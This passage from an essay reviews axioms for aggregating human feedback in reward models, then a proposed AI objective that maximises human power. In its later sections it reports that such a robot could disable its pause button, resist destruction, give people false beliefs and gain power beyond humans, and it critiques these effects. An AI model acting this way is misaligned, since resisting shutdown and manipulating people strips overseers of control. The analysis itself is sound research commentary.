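In the example, W beats three responses by majority, X beats two, Z beats one and Y beats none. Ann's weights produce the ranking W, X, Z, Y, so the rule selects that ranking. Ge and colleagues prove that the rule always satisfies both axioms. It also ranks a response first whenever a majority does, and never demotes a winner because someone has moved it up in their own ranking. They present the rule as a theoretical result and don't claim that it outperforms existing methods. The rule requires knowing or estimating the majority's choice on every pair, and it depends on the assumption that each person's ranking comes from a weighted sum.

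### What the axioms cost

Without that assumption, there may be no weights that satisfy the axioms. If three responses have values of 0, 1 and 2 on a single feature, a linear reward can rank them only in that order or its reverse, so it can never put the middle response first.

Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, measure how far rewards must depart from a weighted sum to satisfy the axioms. They add a separate correction, or slack, to the reward of each response and look for the smallest total slack that satisfies them. The reward of each preferred response must exceed that of the response it beats by at least a margin η. If the majority's preferences contain cycles, the method drops enough of them to break the cycles but keeps all the unanimous ones. The corrected rewards satisfy both axioms and give the top rank to any response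 that beats all the others by majority. The method works for every data set and takes one linear program, whereas the adapted Copeland rule may need a number of linear programs that grows with the square of the number of responses.

For m responses, the smallest total slack is at most about ηm²/4, and in some cases it is at least half that. But the designer chooses the margin η, so a small total doesn't necessarily mean that little is lost. If every weight were zero and the responses were ordered by slack alone, a tiny margin would make the total tiny, but the rewards would be useless for any new response.

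A correction exists only for responses that people have already compared, so a deployed model must score new responses with the weighted sum alone. But the weights that need the least slack may put many pairs in the wrong order. In one example from Nasipuri and colleagues, four responses have values of −3, −2, −1 and 60 on their only feature. The weight with the least slack reverses four of the six preferences, while a weight of the opposite sign would reverse only two. Nasipuri and colleagues therefore add a penalty for the pairs that the weighted sum gets wrong, which reduces the number of errors but requires more slack.

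They tested both versions on data from the Habermas Machine, a system that writes statements for groups deliberating on a topic. In each case, five people had ranked four statements. The sample of 500 cases contained 2,000 statements, each with 768 features. The table shows how many preferences the weighted sum reversed.

| Method | All pairs | Unanimous pairs | Other majority pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
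| Bradley–Terry | 17.5% | 2.2% | 22.7% |
| Least slack | 1.6% | 0.7% | 1.9% |
| Least slack with a penalty for errors | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.7% |

The new methods removed more than nine tenths of the reversals, which shows that most of the Bradley–Terry violations in these data were avoidable, though even the best method still reversed a few unanimous preferences. The new methods also ran faster, in 5 and 12 minutes compared with 50. But Nasipuri and colleagues counted the reversals in the same cases that they used for fitting, and a method with 768 adjustable weights that aims directly at these preferences can easily fit them. This test doesn't show how well the methods would rank new statements, which is what a reward model is for.

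### Larger models and better data

Real reward models are far more flexible than a weighted sum, but greater flexibility does not always prevent these failures. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) prove that both axioms can still fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree. Their counterexample needs k(k + 1) + 2 responses for degree k, which is 4 for a linear reward and 112 for degree 10. Pareto optimality can also fail for a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width above one, as long as its parameters have a suitable limit.

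Each counterexample is built for a reward model of a specific size, and a larger model could fit the same data correctly. So these theorems show that no fixed size is safe for all possible data, but they don't show that large reward models often reverse unanimous preferences in practice.

Hollender and Kraiczy then keep the linear reward and change the data. In the example with Ann, Bob and Cat, W and Y are about 45 points apart and Y and Z only 1.4, so the first pair has much more influence on the fit. Suppose instead that all comparisons have the same length and their directions are spread evenly, so every trade-off between features appears equally often. Hollender and Kraiczy prove that standard losses, including Bradley–Terry, then satisfy Pareto optimality if at least two voters have different weights. The guarantee also covers pairs that nobody has compared.

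The proof treats each voter's weights, and the fitted weights, as arrows. If the data are perfectly even and the fitted arrow's length is fixed, each voter's loss depends only on the angle between that voter's arrow and the fitted one, and a smaller angle means a smaller loss. Suppose the fitted weights rate a change to a response as bad or neutral even though every voter likes it. Turning the fitted arrow far enough in the direction of that change reduces its angle with every voter's arrow, which lowers every voter's loss. The original weights therefore can't have been optimal.

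Rescaling all comparisons to the same length is easy, but covering all directions evenly may require reweighting the data or collecting more. Equal lengths alone don't always work, though they are enough for Ann, Bob and Cat. After rescaling, the Bradley–Terry fit gives the length feature a weight of −0.33 and the evidence feature a weight of 1.13, so Z correctly ranks above Y. But X now ranks above W, although Ann and Bob prefer W.

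Hollender and Kraiczy also prove that majority consistency can fail even with perfectly even data, but they doubt that this is a defect. Suppose 51 per cent of voters share one set of weights and 49 per cent share another. Majority consistency requires the reward to match the first group exactly, and to switch completely to the second if a few voters change sides. Many people would prefer a compromise. This is a good argument against the axiom and also against the adapted Copeland rule, which gives Cat no influence over the final ranking.

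### Axioms for elections and axioms for texts

The basic axioms for measuring income inequality ruled out some measures, such as the variance of logarithms, but left the Gini and many others. Here the default method fails both axioms. Failing Pareto optimality is a strong reason to reject it, because no one in the group benefits from a reward that overrides a preference they all share. Failing majority consistency is a weaker reason, because that axiom suits an election, where a single candidate has to take office, better than a chatbot, which can present several views. Conitzer and colleagues suggest, for example, choosing three representative answers and combining them in one response.

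Unanimity is rare when many people judge the same pair, so Hollender and Kraiczy think the axiom is more relevant when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. This is close to Constitutional AI, in which an AI model compares responses according to such principles. If a reward model violates the axiom in this setting, it can give a response a higher reward than one that is more helpful, more honest and less harmful.

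Near copies are a bigger problem for texts than for elections, because a language model can easily produce dozens of paraphrases of one answer. Conitzer and colleagues therefore stress independence of clones, the requirement that adding a near copy of one option doesn't affect which of the others wins. Borda's rule badly violates it, as the colours show. Halpern and colleagues describe a modified Bradley–Terry loss that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, so that adding one more paraphrase hardly changes the rewards. This method still requires someone to decide how to measure the distance between two texts.

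Anonymity, the axiom that everyone's vote should count equally, may matter less for human feedback than in an election. Conitzer and colleagues note that developers might reasonably give more weight to experienced evaluators. That could be sensible for a question about medicine but hard to defend for one about abortion, so a single axiom may not suit all prompts.

### Missing intensities

All these rules are limited by their use of comparisons, which record which response somebody prefers but not how strongly. Halpern and colleagues imagine one response that gives everybody a benefit of 2, and another that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. The first half prefer the second response, and the other half prefer the first. Comparisons would look the same if everybody were indifferent, so a developer who wants to favour equal benefits can't tell from them which response to choose. Power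 means and Atkinson indices can't be calculated without the size of each person's benefit.

The loss of welfare can be large. Halpern and colleagues assume that people's benefits range from 0 to 1 and that their answers follow the Bradley–Terry model, where η measures how sharply they distinguish between responses. They find that when η is large, the response with the highest Borda score can provide as little as about 1/η of the best possible average benefit. A maximal lottery guarantees about 2/η of it, and no rule can do better in the worst case if each person makes only one comparison.

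Under mild conditions, asking each person for two comparisons instead of one reveals how different kinds of preferences are distributed in the population, so a developer can optimize whichever welfare function they choose. The time people take to answer also gives some indication of how strongly they feel. A developer could use such methods to learn whether Cat is mildly annoyed by long responses or can't use them at all, but not whether this is because she is impatient or has a reading disability. Many people would think the reason affects how much weight her preference deserves.

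Conitzer and colleagues sketch a method in which each evaluator would justify a ranking by saying how well the responses satisfy principles from a fixed menu. The system would learn to rate responses on each principle separately, and then to combine the ratings. This preserves more information, but it limits evaluators to reasons the designers thought of, and combining the ratings raises the problem of aggregation again.

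### Letting people state their own axioms

*Axiomatic Choice* (Abramowitz and Mattei, 2025) proposes a framework in which people can express norms about how a decision is made as well as about its outcome. It describes a decision by its input (such as people's rankings), its rule and its outcome. An axiom is any statement that separates acceptable decisions from unacceptable ones. It can concern the input ("enough people must take part"), the rule ("use the Borda count") or the outcome ("the winner must come from a certain party"). It can also combine them, as in "there must be no other outcome that everyone prefers". Someone who accepts a chatbot's answer only if the developers consulted enough people can express that condition as an axiom, but not by picking the better of two texts.

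The extra freedom creates a problem that Abramowitz and Mattei call the Decision-Evaluation Paradox. People can follow an axiom in every decision and still end up with decisions that, taken together, violate it. Suppose an axiom allows only the rule "always say yes" when the input is 1, and only the rule "always say no" when the input is 2. Anyone who follows it will say yes for 1 and no for 2. But together these decisions follow the rule "yes for 1, no for 2", which the axiom never allows.

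A more realistic case is the instruction "use the Copeland rule if some option beats all the others by majority, and otherwise use Borda". For the 23 voters, whose preferences form a cycle, this selects C, the Borda winner. But it would be misleading to tell a voter who insists on the Borda count as a matter of principle that Borda decided the result, because the same instruction selects blue for the five people and their colours, while the Borda count selects red. A voter who only cares that the Borda winner wins in this case has no such complaint. Developers who want to justify a reward model to the public would therefore have to reveal the whole procedure, including what it would have done with different feedback.

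Axiomatic Choice is so far a language for stating norms, and Abramowitz and Mattei leave open how to elicit norms from people and translate ordinary sentences into axioms. Different people's axioms will also conflict. Abramowitz and Mattei show that when some axioms concern rules and others concern outcomes, there may be no single rule that satisfies as many people as possible in every case. Choosing the best rule separately for each case doesn't solve this problem, because people who care about the rule would be accepting one that the developers don't apply consistently.

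## Human power: an AI objective derived from axioms

A reward model estimates what people want. An AI system could instead try to increase what people are able to achieve, whatever their goals turn out to be. This objective requires a formula for human power. Economists faced a similar problem around 1990, when they tried to measure how much freedom a set of options gives the person choosing from it.

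### Counting options

Pattanaik and Xu (1990) used three axioms to rank sets of options by freedom of choice:

- **No choice:** all sets with only one option offer the same freedom.
- **Some choice:** two options offer more freedom than either of them alone.
- **Independence:** adding the same new option to two sets, or removing one that they share, doesn't change how they rank.

They proved that the only ranking that satisfies all three is the one that counts the options. Suppose Jill can become a teacher or an engineer, and Jack can become a miner or a cleaner. By the first axiom, teaching alone ties with mining alone. Adding engineering to both shows that "teacher or engineer" ties with "miner or engineer". Engineering alone also ties with cleaning alone, so adding mining to both makes "miner or engineer" tie with "miner or cleaner". Jill and Jack are therefore equally free, whatever the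 jobs are like. The same steps work for larger sets.

Pattanaik and Xu themselves call counting a "naive principle", and many readers take the theorem as evidence against the axioms. Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, relaxed the axioms to find out which one is responsible for this result. If a second option need not increase freedom, the only additional ranking treats all sets as equal. If removing a shared option may also affect the ranking, the other possible rankings count options up to some limit and ignore the rest. None of these rankings considers what the options are, so Foster considers the first axiom the key one.

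Amartya Sen objects that the freedom a set of options gives depends on how we value them, so three terrible jobs offer less freedom than three good ones. He had already argued in *Freedom of Choice* (1987) that combining a person's capabilities into one measure is "inescapably evaluational". He agrees with Pattanaik and Xu that unchosen options matter. Someone who is fasting may eat as little as someone who is starving, for example, but has the option to eat.

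Foster thinks counting makes more sense when we know nothing about the options except how many there are. If we know which preferences a person might have, one set offers at least as much freedom as another when, under each of those preferences, its best option is at least as good as the other's. This dominance criterion leaves many pairs of sets unranked. Kenneth Arrow's method gives a complete ranking by assigning probabilities to the preferences, and it can lead back to counting if all possible preferences are equally likely. An AI system that doesn't know people's goals is in a similar position.

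### From possible goals to one person's power

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Heitzig and Potham derive an objective for an AI system, which they call a robot. The paper builds on their 2025 paper, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, which chose similar formulas to fit a list of desired properties. The newer paper proves that axioms force many of these formulas.

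The robot has a model of how the world works and of how people would behave if they had a given goal, but it forms no beliefs about their actual goals. A goal is a set of states that a person might want the world to be in. The objective has five levels, and a last step turns it into actions.

| Level | Formula | Chosen without an axiom | Parameters left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability C to attain one goal | 1 if the goal holds now, otherwise γₕ × the expected capability at the next step | The simplest form that the axioms allow | γₕ, between 0 and 1 |
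| One person's power I | log₂ Σ C^ζ, over all possible goals | The unit (bits) | ζ > 1 |
| Power across people P | −log₂ Σ 2^(−ξI), over all people | The unit | ξ > 0 |
| Power across time T | −log₂ Σ γᵣᵘ 2^(−ηP), over all steps u = 0, 1, 2, … | The sign of η and the unit | γᵣ, between 0 and 1, and η > 0 |
| Power under uncertainty L | −log₂ of the expected value of 2^(−ρT) | The sign of ρ and the unit | ρ > 0 |
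| Choice of action | Probability proportional to 2^(βQ), where Q is the long-term power expected after the action | The commonest form of this kind | β > 0 |

At the first level, the axioms require capability to be 0 exactly when the person can't reach the goal, and 1 when the goal already holds. Capability must also depend in a consistent way on the capabilities the person may have at the next step. Many formulas meet these requirements. Heitzig and Potham say stricter axioms would be hard to defend here, and that it seems "more honest to make a pragmatic choice". In their formula, capability is the probability of attaining the goal, discounted for delay. If the discount factor γₕ is 0.99, a 90 per cent chance of success at the next step gives a capability of 0.89, slightly less than certain success in ten steps (0.90).

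The formula for one person's power follows in five steps:

1. All goals count alike, and goals with the same capability in two situations don't affect the comparison between them. With continuity, this makes power an increasing function of a sum, Σ f(C). (Foster had conjectured a result of this form for options that are only partly available.)
2. Adding an unreachable goal changes nothing, so f(0) = 0.
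3. Reliable goals count for more. Shifting capability from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, for instance from 0.4 and 0.6 to 0.2 and 0.8, raises power. This is the transfer principle in reverse, and it means that f must get steeper as capability rises.
4. Multiplying all capabilities by the same number, as a delay would, doesn't change the ranking. As with scale invariance in the derivation of the Atkinson index, this makes f a power function, C^ζ. By step 3, ζ is greater than 1.
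5. Power in separate areas of life adds up. Someone who can choose between two jobs and, independently, among four towns has eight combinations. The total should be the power from the jobs plus the power from the towns, which requires a logarithm (1 + 2 = 3 bits).

Read literally, the axiom in step 4 never applies, because Heitzig and Potham also require every state of the world to belong to at least one possible goal. A goal that already holds has a capability of 1, so a person always has at least one capability of 1, and no situation can have all its capabilities scaled down from another's. The derivation works if we replace this requirement with a weaker one, that people can always reach at least one goal.

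If a person can attain any one of k goals with certainty, the formula gives log₂ k, which ranks people exactly as counting their attainable goals does. Sen's criticism of counting therefore applies here too. If each colour of uniform is a separate goal, somebody who can choose only among four colours has 2 bits of power, while somebody who can choose between medicine and teaching has 1.

Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that a list of goals can distort the measure by including more variations of some goals than of others. One of their alternatives treats every possible state as a goal, but then the result depends on how finely the world model divides the world. They also suggest weighting goals by the probability that people have them. This would reduce the weight of the uniform colours, but the robot would have to estimate what people want.

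The choice of ζ raises a separate difficulty. Heitzig and Potham suggest 2 because it makes the scale symmetrical: full control over k outcomes gives log₂ k, and k equally likely outcomes that the person can't influence give −log₂ k. But suppose someone can choose between two coin tosses, one that decides between jobs A and B and another that decides between jobs C and D. Their capability is one half for each of the four jobs. With ζ = 2, the squares add up to 1, so their power is 0 bits, the same as for someone assigned to job A. Many people would say that the person who can choose between the coin tosses has at least some power.

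### Power across people

Heitzig and Potham say they want strong inequality aversion because their main worry is disempowerment. They combine individual powers with the following axioms.

| Axiom | In words | What it forces |
|---|---|---|
| Individualism and anonymity | Only the amounts of individual power matter, not who has them | |
| Monotonicity and continuity | More power for anyone raises the total, without jumps | |
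| Independence | People with the same power under both options don't affect the comparison | With the axioms above, the total depends on Σ f(I) |
| Disempowerment focus | Adding a person with unlimited power changes nothing | f(I) approaches 0 as I grows |
| Delay invariance | Multiplying everyone's capabilities by the same number doesn't change the ranking | f is linear or exponential |
| Inequality aversion | The transfer principle holds for bits of power | f flattens out as I grows |
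| Limited trade-off | No gain to one person can offset certain losses to another who was equally powerful | f has an upper limit |
| Single-person additivity | If there is only one person, power in separate areas of life adds up | The outer function is a logarithm |

The exponential comes from delay invariance, which requires the ranking to stay the same when all capabilities are multiplied by the same number. Because power is a logarithm, this multiplication adds the same amount to everyone's power in bits. The ranking must therefore be unaffected by such additions, so the ratio f″/f′ must be constant, as in the derivation of the Kolm index. The function f can then be a straight line, an exponential that rises ever faster, or −2^(−ξI), which rises towards zero.

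Heitzig and Potham use either inequality aversion or limited trade-off to rule out the first two. Disempowerment focus already rules them out, because a function that approaches zero from below can't grow without limit. The other axioms therefore imply both inequality aversion and limited trade-off, so someone who objects to applying the transfer principle to power must also reject one of those other axioms. Testing the axioms for independence, as Thomson recommends, would have revealed this redundancy.

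The formula protects a person's last choice up to a point. Suppose k + 1 people have 1 bit each, meaning a choice between two certain goals. One of them falls to 0 bits, and the other k gain. Heitzig and Potham prove that no gain can make up for this loss if k is at most 2^ξ − 1:

- Before the change, each of the k + 1 people adds 2^(−ξ) to the sum inside the logarithm. Together they add (k + 1) × 2^(−ξ), which is at most 1.
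- Afterwards, the person with 0 bits alone adds 2⁰ = 1. The other k people each add something more than zero, however powerful they have become.
- The sum is therefore larger than before. P is minus its logarithm, so P has fallen. (Anyone else whose power stays the same adds the same amount both times.)

With ξ = 2, this protects one person against gains to three others but not to four, because the sum for the five people starts at 1.25 and falls below that if those four each end up with more than 2 bits. With a thousand others, the sum falls if each goes from 2 options to slightly more than 2.003. Protecting one person's last choice against gains to eight billion others would take a ξ of about 33. Heitzig and Potham link the corollary to the idea of minimal individual rights, but a right that can be outweighed by small gains to enough people is weaker than what most people mean by a right.

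The protection is much stronger when the others already have many options. If they start with 10 bits, or 1,024 options, any gain to one of them reduces the sum by less than 0.000001. Even unlimited power for 786,000 of them would not make up for one person's fall from 1 bit to 0.

This happens partly because the axioms apply to bits. If we count certain options instead, the formula ranks populations as an Atkinson index of welfare does, with ε = 1 + ξ. The 2025 paper sets ξ = 1, so ε is 2, as in the World Bank's Prosperity Gap. Transferring a bit from a person with 1,024 options to one with 2 leaves them with 512 and 4, so the first person loses 512 options and the second gains only 2. The transfer principle for income is easier to accept because total income stays the same.

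### Time, uncertainty and the order of adding up

The axioms for time resemble those for people but also give earlier power more weight. Heitzig and Potham's theorem leaves three families of formulas. They choose the one with η > 0 because they want the robot to even out power over time. This choice, too, seems unnecessary, since only this family satisfies their axiom that adding a final step with unlimited power changes nothing.

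For uncertainty, the axioms again leave three families, but this time they don't determine which one to use. Heitzig and Potham choose ρ > 0 to give the robot an incentive to reduce uncertainty. A practical reason to use ρ = 1 is that it lets the robot compute the objective step by step.

The order of the levels is also a pragmatic choice. Heitzig and Potham combine people first and then time, partly because this gives a measure of humanity's power at each moment. They point out that one could instead calculate each person's lifetime power first. The order matters for fairness. Suppose that in one society two people take turns having 1 bit and 3 bits of power, while in another one person always has 1 bit and the other always has 3. Both societies have the same distribution at every moment, so the chosen order gives them the same value. The alternative order, with ξ = 2 and ρ = 1, gives the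 society that takes turns a higher value.

The designer has to set seven numbers: γₕ, γᵣ, ζ, ξ, η, ρ and β. β sets how strongly the robot favours the best action. Heitzig and Potham advise against full maximization because their measure will almost certainly miss some aspects of power, and a strict maximizer could drive those to terrible values. The designer must also supply the set of possible goals, the world model and the model of human behaviour.

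### What the robot would do

Heitzig and Potham work out the robot's behaviour in several simple models. One concerns confirming an order. A person wants A or B but says the wrong thing 10 per cent of the time. If the robot obeys immediately, the person's capability is 0.89 with γₕ = 0.99. If it asks for confirmation once and starts again whenever the answers differ, capability rises to 0.96. Asking twice lowers it slightly because of the delay. So the robot asks once and then obeys. (The 2025 paper says it would ask twice with the same numbers.)

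The robot also makes binding commitments when it can, since people can plan better if they know how it will react. It limits the number of options it offers, because people make more mistakes when they have many to choose from. The best number is about (e^b − 1)/(ζ − 1), where b measures how accurately the person chooses. With b = 3 and ζ = 2, this gives about 19 options.

That menu is still surprisingly long. The person would get what they wanted only 53 per cent of the time, compared with 95 per cent with two options. For people who choose more accurately, the formula gives even longer menus, and the success rate falls towards one half. Raising ζ to 10 would bring the success rate to about 90 per cent, but a choice between two coin tosses would then count as −8 bits, far worse than a certain outcome with no choice, so it is hard to find one value of ζ that gives sensible results in both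 cases.

In another model, the robot controls whether people have a button that pauses it and a button that destroys it. Each button gives a person an extra choice, worth 1 bit, but they lose the robot's help when they press it. The robot usually enables the pause button, since the loss is temporary. Destruction is permanent, so the robot enables that button only if it estimates that people are very unlikely to press it.

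The robot also disables the pause button if it expects people to press it too often or if it estimates that its help is very valuable. Heitzig and Potham give an example in which the robot's help is worth 10 bits, and find that it allows pausing only if the chance of a pause at each step is below about 1 in 11. But their proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the objective raises 2 to a negative multiple of the number of bits. With the objective's formula and ξ × η = 1, the limit is about 1/(2^d − 1), where d is the value of the robot's help in bits. The limit is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits and 1 in 3 for 2 bits, and for 1 bit or less the robot always allows pausing. A robot that people depend on would therefore disable the button at a much lower chance of a pause than the paper suggests.

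Heitzig and Potham also list several effects without formally analyzing them. They expect the robot to follow social norms that help people attain their goals, to divide resources fairly equally, and to withhold the means of self-harm unless it predicts that the person probably won't use them that way. They list unwelcome effects too. The robot might gain more power than the people it helps, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand. It might also give people false beliefs about one another if accurate beliefs would lead them to cooperate less.

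### Axioms, world model or intuition

An unwelcome prediction could mean that an axiom is wrong, that the world model is wrong, or that we should change our minds about what is unwelcome. Heitzig and Potham are inclined to take the last possibility seriously. They argue that effects such as manipulation occur only when they increase human power as measured by L, so it isn't clear that these effects are undesirable. This is not a strong defence, because the effects are a reason to doubt that L measures the right thing.

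Changing the world model while keeping the axioms can change the prediction. The robot's resistance to destruction depends on the model's assumption that its help is useful. Heitzig and Potham suggest building in some probability that the robot will break down or become corrupted, which should make it less willing to let people depend on it. If the risk is high enough, a destroy button protects human power. In that case, the axioms may be acceptable and the simple model too optimistic. But the robot acts on its own model, and people would need the button most when that model is wrong. A designer who isn't sure of the model therefore has a good reason to keep the button out of the robot's control, even though the axioms don't require it.

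Intuition can also be wrong. When an AI runs a patient's ventilator, a short delay or a request for confirmation seems better than shutting down instantly on command, even though the rule that an AI should always let people switch it off sounds right at first.

Manipulation is different, because a more accurate world model could make the robot better at it. The problem comes from the axiom that capability depends only on the probabilities of what happens, so a false belief that helps people coordinate counts as an improvement. Foster describes Sen's distinction between the opportunities people have and the process by which they choose. In his example, society removes engineering from a graduate's options, or somebody pressures her into another job. We may object to the process even if she ends up in a job she would have chosen freely. Heitzig and Potham measure only opportunities. They propose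 a separate penalty for letting people hold false beliefs about others' behaviour, which would help but is not derived from the axioms.

Disempowerment focus has a consequence that Heitzig and Potham don't discuss: adding a person lowers P unless that person has unlimited power. With ξ = 2, one person with 10 bits gives a total of 20, and two such people give 19. The paper treats the set of people as fixed, so its robot never has to compare populations of different sizes. The paper says only in general terms that population ethics will cause problems. A robot whose world model included births would have a reason to prevent them, however free the children would be.

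Second, under the corresponding axiom for time, every additional step with limited power lowers the future's score. Suppose there is one person, ξ, η and ρ are all 1, and γᵣ is 0.99. If the person has 1 bit for 100 steps and then a final step with 0 bits, L is −5. If only the final step remains, L is 0, so ending everything immediately scores higher. This holds whenever the person would have fewer than about 100 options at each step. A designer can avoid the result by modelling death as a state that continues, with 0 bits at every later step. Then carrying on scores −6.1 and ending immediately scores −6.6. But an axiom that makes survival depend on how death is modelled deserves suspicion, and this one would conflict with a requirement that extra time with some power is better than no extra time.

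Replacing an axiom may create new conflicts. Gustafsson (2020), in *A Paradox for the Intrinsic Value of Freedom of Choice*, argues that five conditions should each hold if freedom of choice is valuable for its own sake, and derives a paradox from them. As with the incompatibility results for inequality, one can respond by giving up either a condition or the idea the conditions were meant to express.

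### Evidence so far

The 2026 paper contains proofs and toy models but no experiments, and leaves testing to a companion paper. The only empirical test in the two papers is a small simulation from 2025, in which Heitzig and Potham placed one robot and one simulated human in a grid, with a locked door between the human and a green square. The robot didn't know that the human wanted to reach the square, and its objective treated every open cell as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of the way.

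The result shows that a robot can learn to help in a simple case without knowing the person's goal. But opening the door makes many more cells reachable, so almost any measure that rewards more options would favour it, even a simple count of them. The simulation had no buttons for pausing or destroying the robot, and no choices between goals of very different value. It also had only one human, so it couldn't test the axioms about inequality. Heitzig and Potham call for independent attempts to find failures in the whole approach, and for tests with real people in large, safety-critical environments.
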